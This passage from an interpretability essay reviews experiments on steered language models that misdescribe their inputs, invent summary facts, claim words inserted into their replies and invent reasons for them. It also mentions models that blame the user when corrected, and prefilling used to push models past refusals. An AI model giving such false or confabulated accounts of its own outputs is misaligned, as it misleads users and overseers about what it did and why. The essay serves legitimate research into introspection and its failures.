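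A steered model that misdescribes its input may have represented the text wrongly, so that even an accurate report of that representation would be false. The steering vector may instead have left the representation intact and made certain words more likely in the answer. The model may be describing its own output, which becomes part of its context and may already be incoherent. Or it may have made up a story that suits the question. Several of these can happen at once. Much of the published evidence consists of single quoted replies, which rarely show which explanations apply, and nobody seems to have counted how often steered models misdescribe a text.

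### Dust, hands and cameras

In his detection experiment with Claude Opus 4.1, Lindsey applied a "dust" vector during both the question and the reply. At a high strength, the model answered, "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust". Lindsey classes this as an unrealistic claim about sensory input.

At strength 2, about two thirds of the way up the model, the same vector had produced a correct report, in which the model said dust felt "artificially prominent in my processing". With a stronger vector, the model instead described the dust as part of its surroundings. We would expect this if strong steering made the model treat the concept as something it had been shown. A simpler explanation is that "There's a faint" is a natural way to start describing a thought, and a strong dust vector makes "speck of dust" a likely way to finish. The model's record of the prompt need not have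 changed. The phrase "almost insignificant" looks like embellishment. Asking the model to repeat its prompt under the same steering would have helped to separate these explanations.

The other high-strength examples reveal even less about the input. Under the "vegetables" vector, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which Lindsey describes as the model losing its sense of identity. Under "poetry", it wrote about poetry instead of answering. At still higher strengths, the model's output was often garbled, but that doesn't show that its record of the prompt was garbled too.

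Lindsey also asked the model, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which doesn't mention injections. With concept vectors at the best layer and strength 2, the rate of yes answers rose from 20 to 42 percent. If both rates are out of 50 trials, the difference (21 yes answers against 10) is about two and a half standard errors, so steering probably had an effect. But only two of the 50 replies pointed to the injected concept. Under "amphitheaters", the model described concert halls "made of pure cognitive structure rather than stone and wood", and under "memories" it described different textures of remembering. In both replies the model attributed the oddity to its own processing, so neither is a false report about the text.

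The remaining yes answers are hard to interpret. We should expect about ten of them even without steering, whereas the prompt that explained the experiment produced no false positives. The open question may encourage the model to find something to describe, and any disturbance could then make it slightly more likely to do so. We also can't tell from a bare yes whether it refers to the text, the model's processing or the strangeness of being asked.

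In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about senses it doesn't have. They told it that they could give it hands it could feel and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it had them. Other versions offered touch, visual images, or a camera feed showing the user's face. The researchers actually added only a concept vector, from just before "Trial 1" through the reply. They used 821 concepts, at layers 20 to 30 and strengths of 5 to 6. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29 percent of the time.

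Answers to the camera question are the closest to reports about the input, since the question is about whether images are reaching the model. However, a control makes it doubtful that any of these answers came from a corrupted record of the input. When steered at the same layer and strength, Qwen answered yes in 16.3 percent of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without steering, it always said no. The cow question isn't about what the model can sense, so a false sensory representation can't explain the yes answers to it.

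The story in the prompt also matters. When asked plain questions without it, steered Qwen said in 0.4 percent of trials that it had a physical form and in 0.1 percent that it knew what the user looked like. Those trials used only ten concepts and included other layers and weaker steering, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that the prompt supplied much of the story about hands and that steering made the model more likely to go along with it.

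### Summaries that invent facts

A summary is also an input report, and people ask for summaries much more often than they ask about injected thoughts. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers added vectors for properties of the summary, such as positive sentiment, toxicity or simple language, in the middle to late layers at strengths of up to 5 in either direction.

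Above a steering strength of about 2, the models' summaries included invented facts that fitted the vector. With stronger steering, the models repeated words closely associated with the vector, and with toxicity vectors, summaries often became just toxic keywords repeated over and over. Larger models' summaries deteriorated less.

Vectors for sentiment led to more invented facts than vectors for readability. This is some evidence against the idea that steering simply scrambles the model's representation of the article, because scrambling should cause factual errors whatever the vector stands for. A model steered toward good news may make some up if the article has none. But a sentiment vector could also make the model read the article as more cheerful than it is. Braun and colleagues did not compare steering while the model reads the article with steering while it writes, so their results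 can't distinguish between these two explanations.

*Don't Ask* (2026) does make that comparison, but for a different kind of report. After a conversation, a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters rated itself on several scales, including focus. The researchers compared steering only the conversation with steering only the question and the start of the answer. Steering only the conversation barely changed most of the ratings, even though it moved the internal measure of the state by 9 to 16 times its usual spread. Steering from the question onward produced 68 to 104 percent of the effect of steering everything. Focus was a partial exception, because steering only the conversation produced 29 percent of the full effect.

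If summaries worked the same way, most invented facts would come from steering the model as it writes. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, though, since a summary has to draw on the earlier text and a self-rating may not. The picture experiments of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also provide a clear counterexample. Gemma-3-27B often claimed to see an absent object even when the vector was added only to the image tokens, so the false reports must have come from those altered tokens rather than from steering during the reply.

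### The Spanish passage that Claude called French

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) contains the most informative case of a steered model misdescribing its input. The case uses directions that each make the model more likely to say one particular word. The researchers found these directions with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to an activation affect the model's final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts.

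They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a short passage in Spanish that never named its language, then set it a task. At the tokens of the question, but not those of the passage, they exchanged the directions for "Spanish" and "French":

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two directions, and its pseudoinverse V⁺ measures how much of each is present in the activation h. The operation σ exchanges the two measurements. If "Spanish" measured 5 and "French" measured 1, they would measure 1 and 5 afterwards, and the rest of the activation would stay the same. The intervention therefore replaced most of one representation with the other. The description of the experiment doesn't specify the layers where this was done.

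| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

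In this case, the researchers swapped the directions and asked Claude to name a famous author in the passage's language. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* presents the case alongside results from suppressing such directions and says Claude attributed the passage to Hugo, but Claude was not asked who wrote the passage. Each task was a separate run, so Claude did not write Spanish and call it French in the same reply. Across eight passages, Claude's answers about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the swap had little effect on continuing the text or spotting the foreign sentence.

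Claude evidently still had a usable record of the passage, but the name of the language was represented wrongly at the question tokens. Making the word "French" more likely would explain the first row of the table but not "Hugo", "Bonjour" and "Franc", which the model apparently inferred from the false label.

The direction for "French" could already contain a little of "Hugo", so the researchers tested for this kind of leak with other prompts. When they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answered 8, but it answered 6 after they swapped "spider" for "ant". Swapping unspoken steps like "spider" worked best at layers about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model used the step to compute the answer. It probably did the same with the Spanish passage, though the check used different questions. Claude's replies were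 fluent and changed consistently with the label, so there is no need to suppose that it was describing broken output or inventing a story.

A similar experiment with line lengths shows the separation more clearly. When researchers asked Claude how wide the lines of a passage were, it answered 46 characters. They then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties at every token, and Claude answered 65. But when they asked it to continue the text, it broke its lines at roughly the right place with or without the swap. The result was the same across 11 passages. This swap covered the passage as well as the question, so the model must have still represented the true width in some other form.

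A model can therefore misstate a property of its text and still use that property correctly. To find out whether the model has lost the information, a researcher should also give it a task that depends on the property but doesn't require the model to name it.

Removing representations tends to make a model vague about its context, while swapping them makes it give a specific wrong answer. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each token, Claude could still extract answers from a passage about as well as before, but its summaries were much worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In ordinary text prediction, its guesses stayed plausible but became more generic.

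Ordinary concept vectors are less precise than these swaps. The researchers made some by Lindsey's method and found that only 6 to 7 percent of their variance lay along a small set of word directions. In a task where Claude thought of an item and named it, swapping along that small part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping along the rest. The part of a "dust" vector that makes a model mention dust may therefore be quite small, and the rest could affect how the model reads the prompt without making it mention dust.

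### Reports that the text is garbled or repeated

If steering damages the stored prompt, we might expect some models to complain that their prompt is garbled, doubled or cut off. Published transcripts contain hardly any examples, and no one has counted them systematically, so we can't say whether such complaints are rare or just unreported.

Scoring methods may be hiding some of these wrong descriptions. Lindsey's judge gave no credit to replies with garbled text or hallucinations. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the judge had a category for replies that mention "scenarios not present in the question", and the researchers left those replies out of their detection rates. A complaint about a doubled prompt could easily have ended up in that category. Searching the discarded replies for complaints about the text would be a simple first step.

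A model might also describe a distorted input as perfectly clear. Another experiment in the Jacobian lens paper blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other. The researchers did not ask the model what the sentence said, but it would presumably name one country without mentioning that the word was unclear. Damage to a stored word could likewise lead a model to report the wrong word confidently.

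Complaints about repetition would be especially hard to interpret, because steering makes models repeat themselves. Braun and colleagues describe loops, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steered models often lost track of the prompt and produced repetitive or irrelevant text. The steered models scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for models given instructions instead. McKenzie and colleagues expected repetition and used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared.

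Suppose a steered model writes that the text keeps repeating itself. If its reply has already looped for a few sentences, the statement is true of its context, since the model processes the prompt and its own reply as one sequence. The model could also be misreading the prompt, because steering adds the same vector to every token, which may make different tokens look more alike. The vector might also make words such as "again" and "echo" more likely. Or the model may have no evidence of repetition and mention it only because it is a plausible fault.

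Some vectors make remarks about odd internal states more likely in general. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), adding an "introspection direction" to Llama-3.1-8B as it generated text made it use more introspective vocabulary. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of 32, where it was about three times as large as at the next best layer. If a model steered with a vector like that mentioned loops or strange patterns, this would be weak evidence that its input was damaged.

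The timing and content of a complaint about repetition can help show what it is based on. If the complaint comes in the first few words, before the reply has repeated anything, the model can't be describing its own loops. A complaint that a particular sentence from the prompt appeared twice points more toward the stored prompt than a complaint about many mentions of "dust" would, because loops in steered output tend to consist of words tied to the vector. A repetition penalty complicates this, since it can keep loops out of the visible reply without removing the model's tendency to produce them. The strongest evidence for the stored prompt as the source would be an immediate complaint about a specific sentence, with the vector applied only to the prompt.

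## How steering can distort the stored input

A steered model may make a false report about its input because steering has altered its stored representation of the text, which the model then reports accurately. This explanation, representational distortion, requires that later computation treat the altered activations as information about the text and that the report follow from them. It is unclear whether the altered representation amounts to a different text or to the same text with something added.

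### Whether any text could produce a steered activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether some prompt could put an unsteered model into the same state that steering does. They write the activation of token i at a fixed layer as

rᵢ = F(r₍<i₎, sᵢ; Θ)

where r₍<i₎ stands for the activations of the earlier tokens, sᵢ is the current token and Θ is the model's parameters. Steering adds λv to this at every position, with λ as the steering strength. A steered activation has a matching text if some prompt, at some position, gives exactly the same activation without steering. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space, so the title says that prompts don't reach the steered states.

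Intuitively, a model with a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts, while its activations lie in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Prompts can therefore produce almost none of the points in that space, and adding a steering vector to an activation produced by one prompt would give exactly the activation produced by another only by coincidence.

To prove this, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and an unsteered one as a function of Θ. They assume that the model is built from real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, and that training started from random parameters and ran for a finite number of steps. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting. So they only need to find one parameter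 setting where the distance is positive, and they construct such settings by hand.

The proof covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, a difference between average activations, because that difference is also an analytic function of Θ. For such differences, the two sets of prompts used to compute the averages must each contain at least two prompts and vary in length and wording. Someone could still choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

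The theorem is about exact matches, so it doesn't show how much steering distorts the stored input. For random vectors it holds however short the vector is, so even steering too weak to change one word of the reply leaves the model in a state that no prompt produces. The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding in real computer arithmetic, although the experiments gave the same result on a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

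No text produces the steered state, so no description of a text can match it exactly. An approximate description may still be good, because a report is only a few words long and many slightly different activations lead to the same words. The accuracy of a report depends more on which text comes closest to the steered state than on whether any text matches it exactly.

### The closest text is usually the original

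Mishra and colleagues have some evidence on this from three small models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used the SipIt algorithm, which recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the right activation, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered every prompt from unsteered activations. When they steered the models against refusing requests or toward an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each, it couldn't match even the first token of any prompt in any model.

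When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they mostly recovered the original prompt. They recovered a question about career advice in full, and a request for a program to hack into a secure network word for word, with an error only in a special token at the end. Even strong steering didn't bring the activations closer to other words. When the researchers gave the recovered prompts to the unsteered model, it behaved normally.

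A little geometry shows why. Suppose the vector is added at one layer, so that the steered activation is r + λv, and let r′ be the activation that some other token would have produced. The other token is closer than the original only if

λ v·(r′ − r) > ½‖r′ − r‖²

To change one token into another, the steering vector has to move the activation more than halfway toward the other token. Most directions in a high-dimensional space don't point toward any particular token, so even a long vector can move an activation far from its original position without taking it to another token.

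I think this is the best evidence against a strong version of the distortion hypothesis, in which the stored prompt comes to resemble a different text, but it has clear limits. SipIt weighs all directions equally, whereas an attention head may respond to only a few. The search considered only prompts of the same length. And refusal and persona vectors don't stand for a particular word. A "bread" vector might well point toward the activations of some actual tokens, but nobody seems to have tested one.

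Longer prompts did not reproduce the steered state any better. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Similar behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a similar state. The researchers leave it to future work to establish how close a prompt can get to the steered state.

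### What an attention head receives

A model's report depends on what its attention heads retrieve from the prompt, and steering can have exactly the same effect on this retrieval as extra text. Zhu and Zhu prove this for one head at one layer. Suppose the last prompt token has attention weight a and value u, and an extra word would have had weight b and value w. Together they would contribute au + bw, with total weight a + b. The original token alone makes the same contribution if steering gives it weight a + b and value (au + bw)/(a + b).

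A single added vector can achieve this if some direction changes the dot product of the token's key with the current query without changing the token's value. For other queries the match is approximate, and the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the queries that match exactly. Imitating several words at once is generally harder.

So an attention head can receive exactly the input an extra word would have given it, even though no text would produce the state as a whole. Later computation could therefore process an injection as if it were text. But Zhu and Zhu construct their vector to have this effect, and an ordinary concept vector may not have it.

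### Why different tokens may look alike

A small example shows how much more alike tokens can become when they all receive the same vector. Take two activations, a and b, of length 1 and at right angles, so that their cosine is 0. Add to both a vector of length α at right angles to each. The dot product becomes α² and each length becomes √(1+α²), so the cosine rises to

α²/(1+α²)

At α = 2 this is 0.8. The difference between the two is still a − b, because the added vector cancels out. But models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, which shrinks the difference to 1/√(1+α²) of its former size, or about 45 percent at α = 2.

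Rescaling could affect attention by shrinking the gaps between scores. Without it, the vector would shift the score of every steered token equally, leaving their relative attention weights unchanged. (This is only approximately true in most current models, which also rotate keys according to position.) Suppose the relevant token is one of 21, and a head scores it 4 points above the rest. The head gives that token about 73 percent of its attention. If the gap shrinks to 45 percent of its original size, the share falls to about 23 percent. The token still gets more attention than any other, but it contributes much less to the head's output.

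The model could classify an input in this condition as repetitive and still copy it correctly. The classification might depend on how similar the tokens are overall, while copying depends on the differences between them, which are smaller but intact. This example illustrates how both could happen, but it isn't evidence that they do. Real activations don't start at right angles, and α = 2 is strong steering. The strongest setting in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector as long as the activation itself. That corresponds to α = 1, where the cosine is 0.5 and the difference keeps 71 percent of its size.

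### An intact record, read wrongly

Steering can also cause a false report without damaging the record. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study steering that adds a vector only to the queries and doesn't edit the keys and values directly. It changes the score of token j relative to token j′ by an amount proportional to

r·(kⱼ − kⱼ′)

where r is the vector and the k's are the two keys. Any vector that isn't at right angles to this difference moves attention from one token to the other.

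Models normally concentrate their attention on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention, and query steering often moved attention from those tokens to less informative ones. After such a shift in one arithmetic problem, Llama-3.1-8B output "the cost of the pizza is not provided", although the price was in the prompt.

Steering hurt performance more on long prompts. In a test that required finding a planted fact among 16,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 97.8 to 72.6 percent. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the vector that drew attention away from the important tokens, accuracy recovered to 88.2 percent. Since that correction acts on the queries, much of the information the model missed must still have been in the stored prompt.

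A model that reports no price in its prompt may therefore have failed to retrieve a price that was stored correctly. Ordinary steering of the residual stream changes queries, keys and values together, so it can both damage the stored input and misdirect retrieval in the same run. Luo and colleagues did not try to separate these effects.

### Altered entries in later turns

In a conversation, the cache also holds the model's own earlier replies. If the model was steered while it wrote them, their entries still carry the effect, and every later turn draws on them. This is sometimes called cache contamination. The stored entries can affect behaviour by themselves. Belitsky and colleagues steer a whole reply by changing the keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt.

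Xenos and colleagues followed conversations with Qwen3-8B over 20 turns, with 30 conversations per method. A judge model scored whether each reply expressed the injected concept and whether it was fluent. The figures are averages over the first three turns and the last three:

| Method | Expressed the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
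| Xenos and colleagues' vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With the ordinary vector, replies collapsed into repetition loops. The unsteered model stayed fluent throughout, so length alone wasn't the cause. The improved vector, which leaves out directions along which other concepts, such as topic or style, vary as much as the intended one, did far less damage. Altered entries can therefore persist for 20 turns without ruining the conversation, depending on the vector.

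However, these results can't show how much of the decline came from the cache, because any loops the model had written were also in the visible text, where they made further loops more likely, and steering continued on every new turn. To separate the causes, a researcher could take the transcript at turn 10, have the model reread it with steering off, and continue from the clean cache. If fluency returned, the altered cache entries would be the cause, and if it didn't, the text would be. Berg and Kaiser kept the text identical, but they measured a choice between two "zones", not fluency or accuracy about the text.

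### Predictions that would separate distortion from a push on the output

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) provides the clearest case of a model working from an altered record. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation at one written state so that it encoded a different state, while the visible token stayed the same. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after control edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match the new move.

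An edit can therefore distort the stored input in this way, at least if the model was trained to use such records and the edit targets exactly the right place. Shih and colleagues found a different pattern with ordinary steering. They used vectors that made one model translate into Spanish and another put verbs into the past tense. The effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the change that a suitable prompt made at the same point. When shortened to the length of that change, they had almost no effect. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new rule, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This suggests that steering pushed the models toward particular words, though the tests covered only a few simple tasks, with the vector added at the last token of the prompt.

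The same approach would work for false reports about an input:

| Test | If the record is distorted | If steering pushes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the prompt but not the reply | The false report remains | It weakens or disappears |
| Steer the reply but give it a clean stored prompt | The false report disappears | It remains |
| Ask for the answer in an arbitrary code | The coded answer is wrong in the same way | The error doesn't carry over to the code |
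| Ask for something that follows from the misread detail | The answer fits the false detail | The answer fits the real text |
| Use random vectors of the same length | Complaints of repetition stay about as common | They become rarer |

The first test is less decisive because a vector added to the prompt also shifts every stored value by the same amount. Attention carries this shift into the reply, where it can push the model toward the concept. The tests with a code and with a follow-up question avoid this problem, since it is not obvious how a push toward "bread" could produce the right code letter or the price of a loaf. Claude's answers about the Spanish passage pass the follow-up test, but in that experiment the researchers edited the question, not the passage.

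The prediction about random vectors applies only to the kind of distortion in the cosine example, which comes from adding the same vector to every token, whatever its direction. If the vector moves tokens toward other words, the errors should depend on its direction and appear first in tokens that have a close neighbour in that direction, since these need the least steering to pass the halfway point to that neighbour.

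The first two tests would not distinguish misdirected reading from a push on the output, because misdirected reading can also happen with a clean record and stop when the reply is unsteered. Luo and colleagues' correction offers a way to tell them apart. If a false report disappears when the researcher removes only the part of the vector that moves attention away from the relevant sentence, the model was probably attending to the wrong part of the text.

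## Claiming or disowning words that someone else inserted

Steering can change what a model says about the history of a conversation as well as about a text in it. In one experiment, Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence, put an unrelated word in the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for that word to the model's activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason for saying it. The model's judgement about the word therefore depends on its stored record of what came before. It is less clear whether that record contains an intention or just an altered version of the sentence.

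### The experiment

A prefill is text that someone else places in a model's reply. Users sometimes prefill a reply to get a model to continue with something it would refuse to start, and Anthropic trains Claude to resist this. Claude models therefore had some training in rejecting words that were out of character.

Lindsey reused the prompt that asks the model what word it thinks about when reading a sentence, but filled in a random word as the model's answer. The next user message was, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Like the copying test, this test used 50 random pairings of sentence and word, and the same range of steering strengths.

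The experiment measured the apology rate, the share of replies in which the model disowned the word. Claude Sonnet 4 answered yes or no to whether each reply claimed the word as intended, so evasive or garbled replies probably counted as apologies. This strengthens the experiment, because a vector that merely damaged the model's answers would have raised the apology rate.

The visible conversation was the same in every condition:

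| Vector | Tokens that receive it | Result in Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Usually an apology |
| The inserted word | The sentence | Fewer apologies |
| A random other word | The sentence | More apologies than with the matching vector |
| The inserted word | The later question | No similar drop in apologies |

In Anthropic's main example, the sentence was about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and the inserted word was "bread". Without steering, the model apologised. With the "bread" vector applied to the sentence, it said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. It then backed away from this explanation, but Lindsey still counted the reply as claiming the word. In a second example, the model invented a more plausible reason and stuck to it.

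In the text, Lindsey calls the drop in apologies significant over a certain range of layers but doesn't quantify it. The drop was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. Some of the smaller drops may be noise, because picking each model's best layer and strength inflates the scores here, as it does in the copying test. The result for Opus 4.1 is more convincing because the drop appeared across neighbouring layers.

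### What the controls rule out

Random vectors, such as one for "volcanoes", made the model claim "bread" less often than a "bread" vector did. This shows that the content of the injection matters, and that the model doesn't claim the word just because a disturbance to the sentence made it less sure of itself.

The control that steers the later question tests whether a "bread" vector only makes the model more favourable to anything about bread when it answers, or more inclined to say yes. If so, steering the question should work at least as well as steering the sentence, since the question comes right before the answer. It worked less well, so the vector has to be present before the inserted word.

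Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy the steered sentence when asked, to make sure the vector had not overwritten the text, for example by making the model read "bread" in a line about a painting. The check used separate runs with a different instruction, so it shows that the wording could survive this kind of steering, but not that it did in each reply where the model claimed the word.

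None of these conditions included a control in which Opus 4.1 chose the word itself, so the results don't show how often it would apologise for its own word. The question suggests that something went wrong, so the model might apologise out of politeness even when its answer was good.

### Why the source is harder to report than the words

A transformer keeps no record of who chose a word. The word "bread" produces the same keys and values whether the model sampled it or a researcher typed it. The chat format also marks the inserted word as the model's own. The model's answer about whether it chose the word can therefore depend only on how well the word fits what came before.

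An ideal judge in this position would compare two probabilities:

odds that someone inserted w = prior odds × q(w) / p(w)

Here p(w) is the probability that the model would have said w at that point, and q(w) is the probability that an outsider would have inserted it. Suppose the prior odds are even and the outsider picks from 50 words, so q(w) is 0.02. If the model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of answering "bread" to a line about a painting, the odds are 2,000 to 1 that someone inserted it. If steering makes that chance appear to be 20 percent in the record, the odds are 10 to 1 that the model chose it. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that claiming the word can be a reasonable conclusion from altered evidence.

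Attention heads can retrieve the wording from the stored prompt, but the model has to infer its source. It can therefore report the words correctly and still be wrong about where they came from. A steering vector can change how well "bread" seems to fit while leaving the wording readable.

The usual answer, that the word was an accident, is also partly wrong about the word's source. The model didn't intend the word, but "accident" still implies that the model produced it by mistake, when someone else inserted it. Because the question offers only "meant it" and "accident", the apology rate doesn't measure whether the model would say that someone else wrote the word.

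### Recomputing the answer or consulting an intention

Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether an inserted word fits. It could go back to the sentence, work out what it would have said, and compare that with the inserted word. Or it could compare the inserted word with the next word it predicted just before the reply began, since the activations from that prediction remain stored with the conversation. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's "intention". An attention head could make this comparison directly if its query represented the word in the reply and its key represented the intended word, because the attention score would then measure how well the two match.

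These are the ends of a spectrum, since the model could also use any record between the raw words and the finished prediction. The experiment rules out the end where the model recomputes its answer from the words alone, because the words never changed and such a model would have apologised in every condition.

Anthropic concludes that the model refers back to what it had planned to say. However, a model could also recompute its answer from the altered record of the sentence. If the vector gives the stored sentence some of the meaning of "bread" without changing its wording, "bread" will seem a natural response, as it would to a sentence about a bakery. That would be representational distortion and wouldn't require a stored intention. The control on the later question can't separate the two accounts because it leaves both the sentence and the intention unaltered, so both accounts predict an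 apology.

A more precise intervention could separate them. A researcher could steer the sentence as before, then restore the clean stored entries for the tokens between the sentence and the inserted word, where the model prepares its reply. If the model still claimed "bread", the altered sentence would be enough to produce the claim. If it apologised again, the claim would depend on the stored prediction. Lindsey does not report such a test.

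In Opus 4.1, the vector reduced apologies most when Lindsey added it slightly over halfway through the model. Adding it about two thirds of the way up, which worked best in the detection and copying experiments, was not effective. Yet when the vector is added at that later layer and the model is free to answer the same prompt, it tends to name the injected word. This means the model disowns "bread" when someone else inserts it, even though it would apparently have said "bread" itself.

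The simplest form of either account doesn't easily explain this, because in both the model compares the inserted word with what it would have said. The heads that make the comparison may sit below the later layer and read the record as it was before the vector was added. They would then be using an earlier, rougher record than the one that determines the model's choice of word. Lindsey concludes more generally that models may use different mechanisms to report a thought and to check whether an output agrees with it.

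### Swapping the stored question in Llama

No one seems to have directly repeated the prefill experiment. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the detection experiment on large open models, and *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt to replicate detection. The closest follow-up is *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), which used Llama-3.1-70B and replaced parts of the stored prompt instead of adding a vector.

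The researchers wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open ("Think of a food") and the other named it ("Describe haggis"). They told the model there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to answer, analyse its answer and give a verdict. They then replaced the stored keys and values of the user's message with those from the other prompt in the pair.

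In one version, Llama freely chose a food and wrote about it, and the researchers then swapped in the stored haggis prompt. After the swap, Llama judged that its own answer had been prefilled. The swap had this effect for all eight pairs when made at some point in the reply, but for only five when made at the first token. In the other version, the researchers prefilled an answer about haggis after the open prompt. For the five topics where Llama reliably detected such prefills, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 before the swap. Afterward, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

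The swap worked even when it came after the answer was finished, just before the model began its analysis. The stored entries for the answer were unchanged, so the model can't have decided whether to claim or disown the answer while reading or writing it. It must compare the answer with the stored user message when it makes that decision.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored message as containing an intention, and one result gives this some support. When the prompt left the topic open, Llama chose the same topic much more consistently than the version of the model without chat training, which suggests that it largely settles on a topic before it starts writing. But the swap also replaces the question. The altered record contains a request to describe haggis, so an answer about some other food looks out of place whether or not the model ever had a plan. Lindsey's original experiment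 is better in this respect because the vector left the sentence readable. A fairer version of the swap would use two open prompts that both let Llama choose a food but usually lead it to choose different ones.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict depends on a general signal of surprise. Llama has internal directions that track how unexpected each token was. The part of the swap along these directions did not change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. So Llama's verdict does not seem to come from a stored score for how unlikely the inserted words were.

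### How often unsteered models accept inserted text

Models easily disown a random word such as "bread", but they are much worse at noticing inserted text that reads like a plausible answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which each model's preference was stable. They then inserted text that argued for the other option and asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where the text was, and never disowned text it had written itself. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, it noticed 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning.

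A model can also react to inserted text without disowning it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a whole earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still claimed the inserted reply as its own in 28 percent of trials.

Style was a major cue. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models disowned it much more often, but they did not consistently return to their own preference more often. A single word has almost no style, so Lindsey's test mostly removes this cue and leaves the question of whether the word fits.

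On longer coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 said "not me" almost regardless of who had written the text, and disowned most of its own successful work. The missing control matters because a high apology rate doesn't show that a model can recognise inserted words unless the model also claims the words it chose itself.

### Invented reasons

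When a steered model says it meant to say "bread", that claim depends on its internal state, because changing the stored sentence changes the answer. The claim is grounded in Lindsey's terms, although it is false as an account of what happened. The model's explanation, that it was thinking about a short story, has much weaker support. No such train of thought led to the word, since a researcher had inserted it, and the apology rate doesn't measure whether the explanation depends on the model's activations.

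Models can also invent reasons that blame someone else. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) steered models toward a topic the user had not requested. When Ou then pointed out the real topic, some models replied that the user must have made a mistake or changed their mind.

A correct verdict can also come with a doubtful reason. In one of Asvin G. and Lindsey's transcripts, with no swap, Llama correctly said that its answer about a colour had been prefilled. It said one phrase seemed more elaborate than its usual language. That explanation may come from the instructions, which included looking for changes of style. In the swap experiments, the verdict changed although the answer's wording did not, so the answer's style can't have caused the change.

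## Steering only while the model reads, and the yes-bias objection

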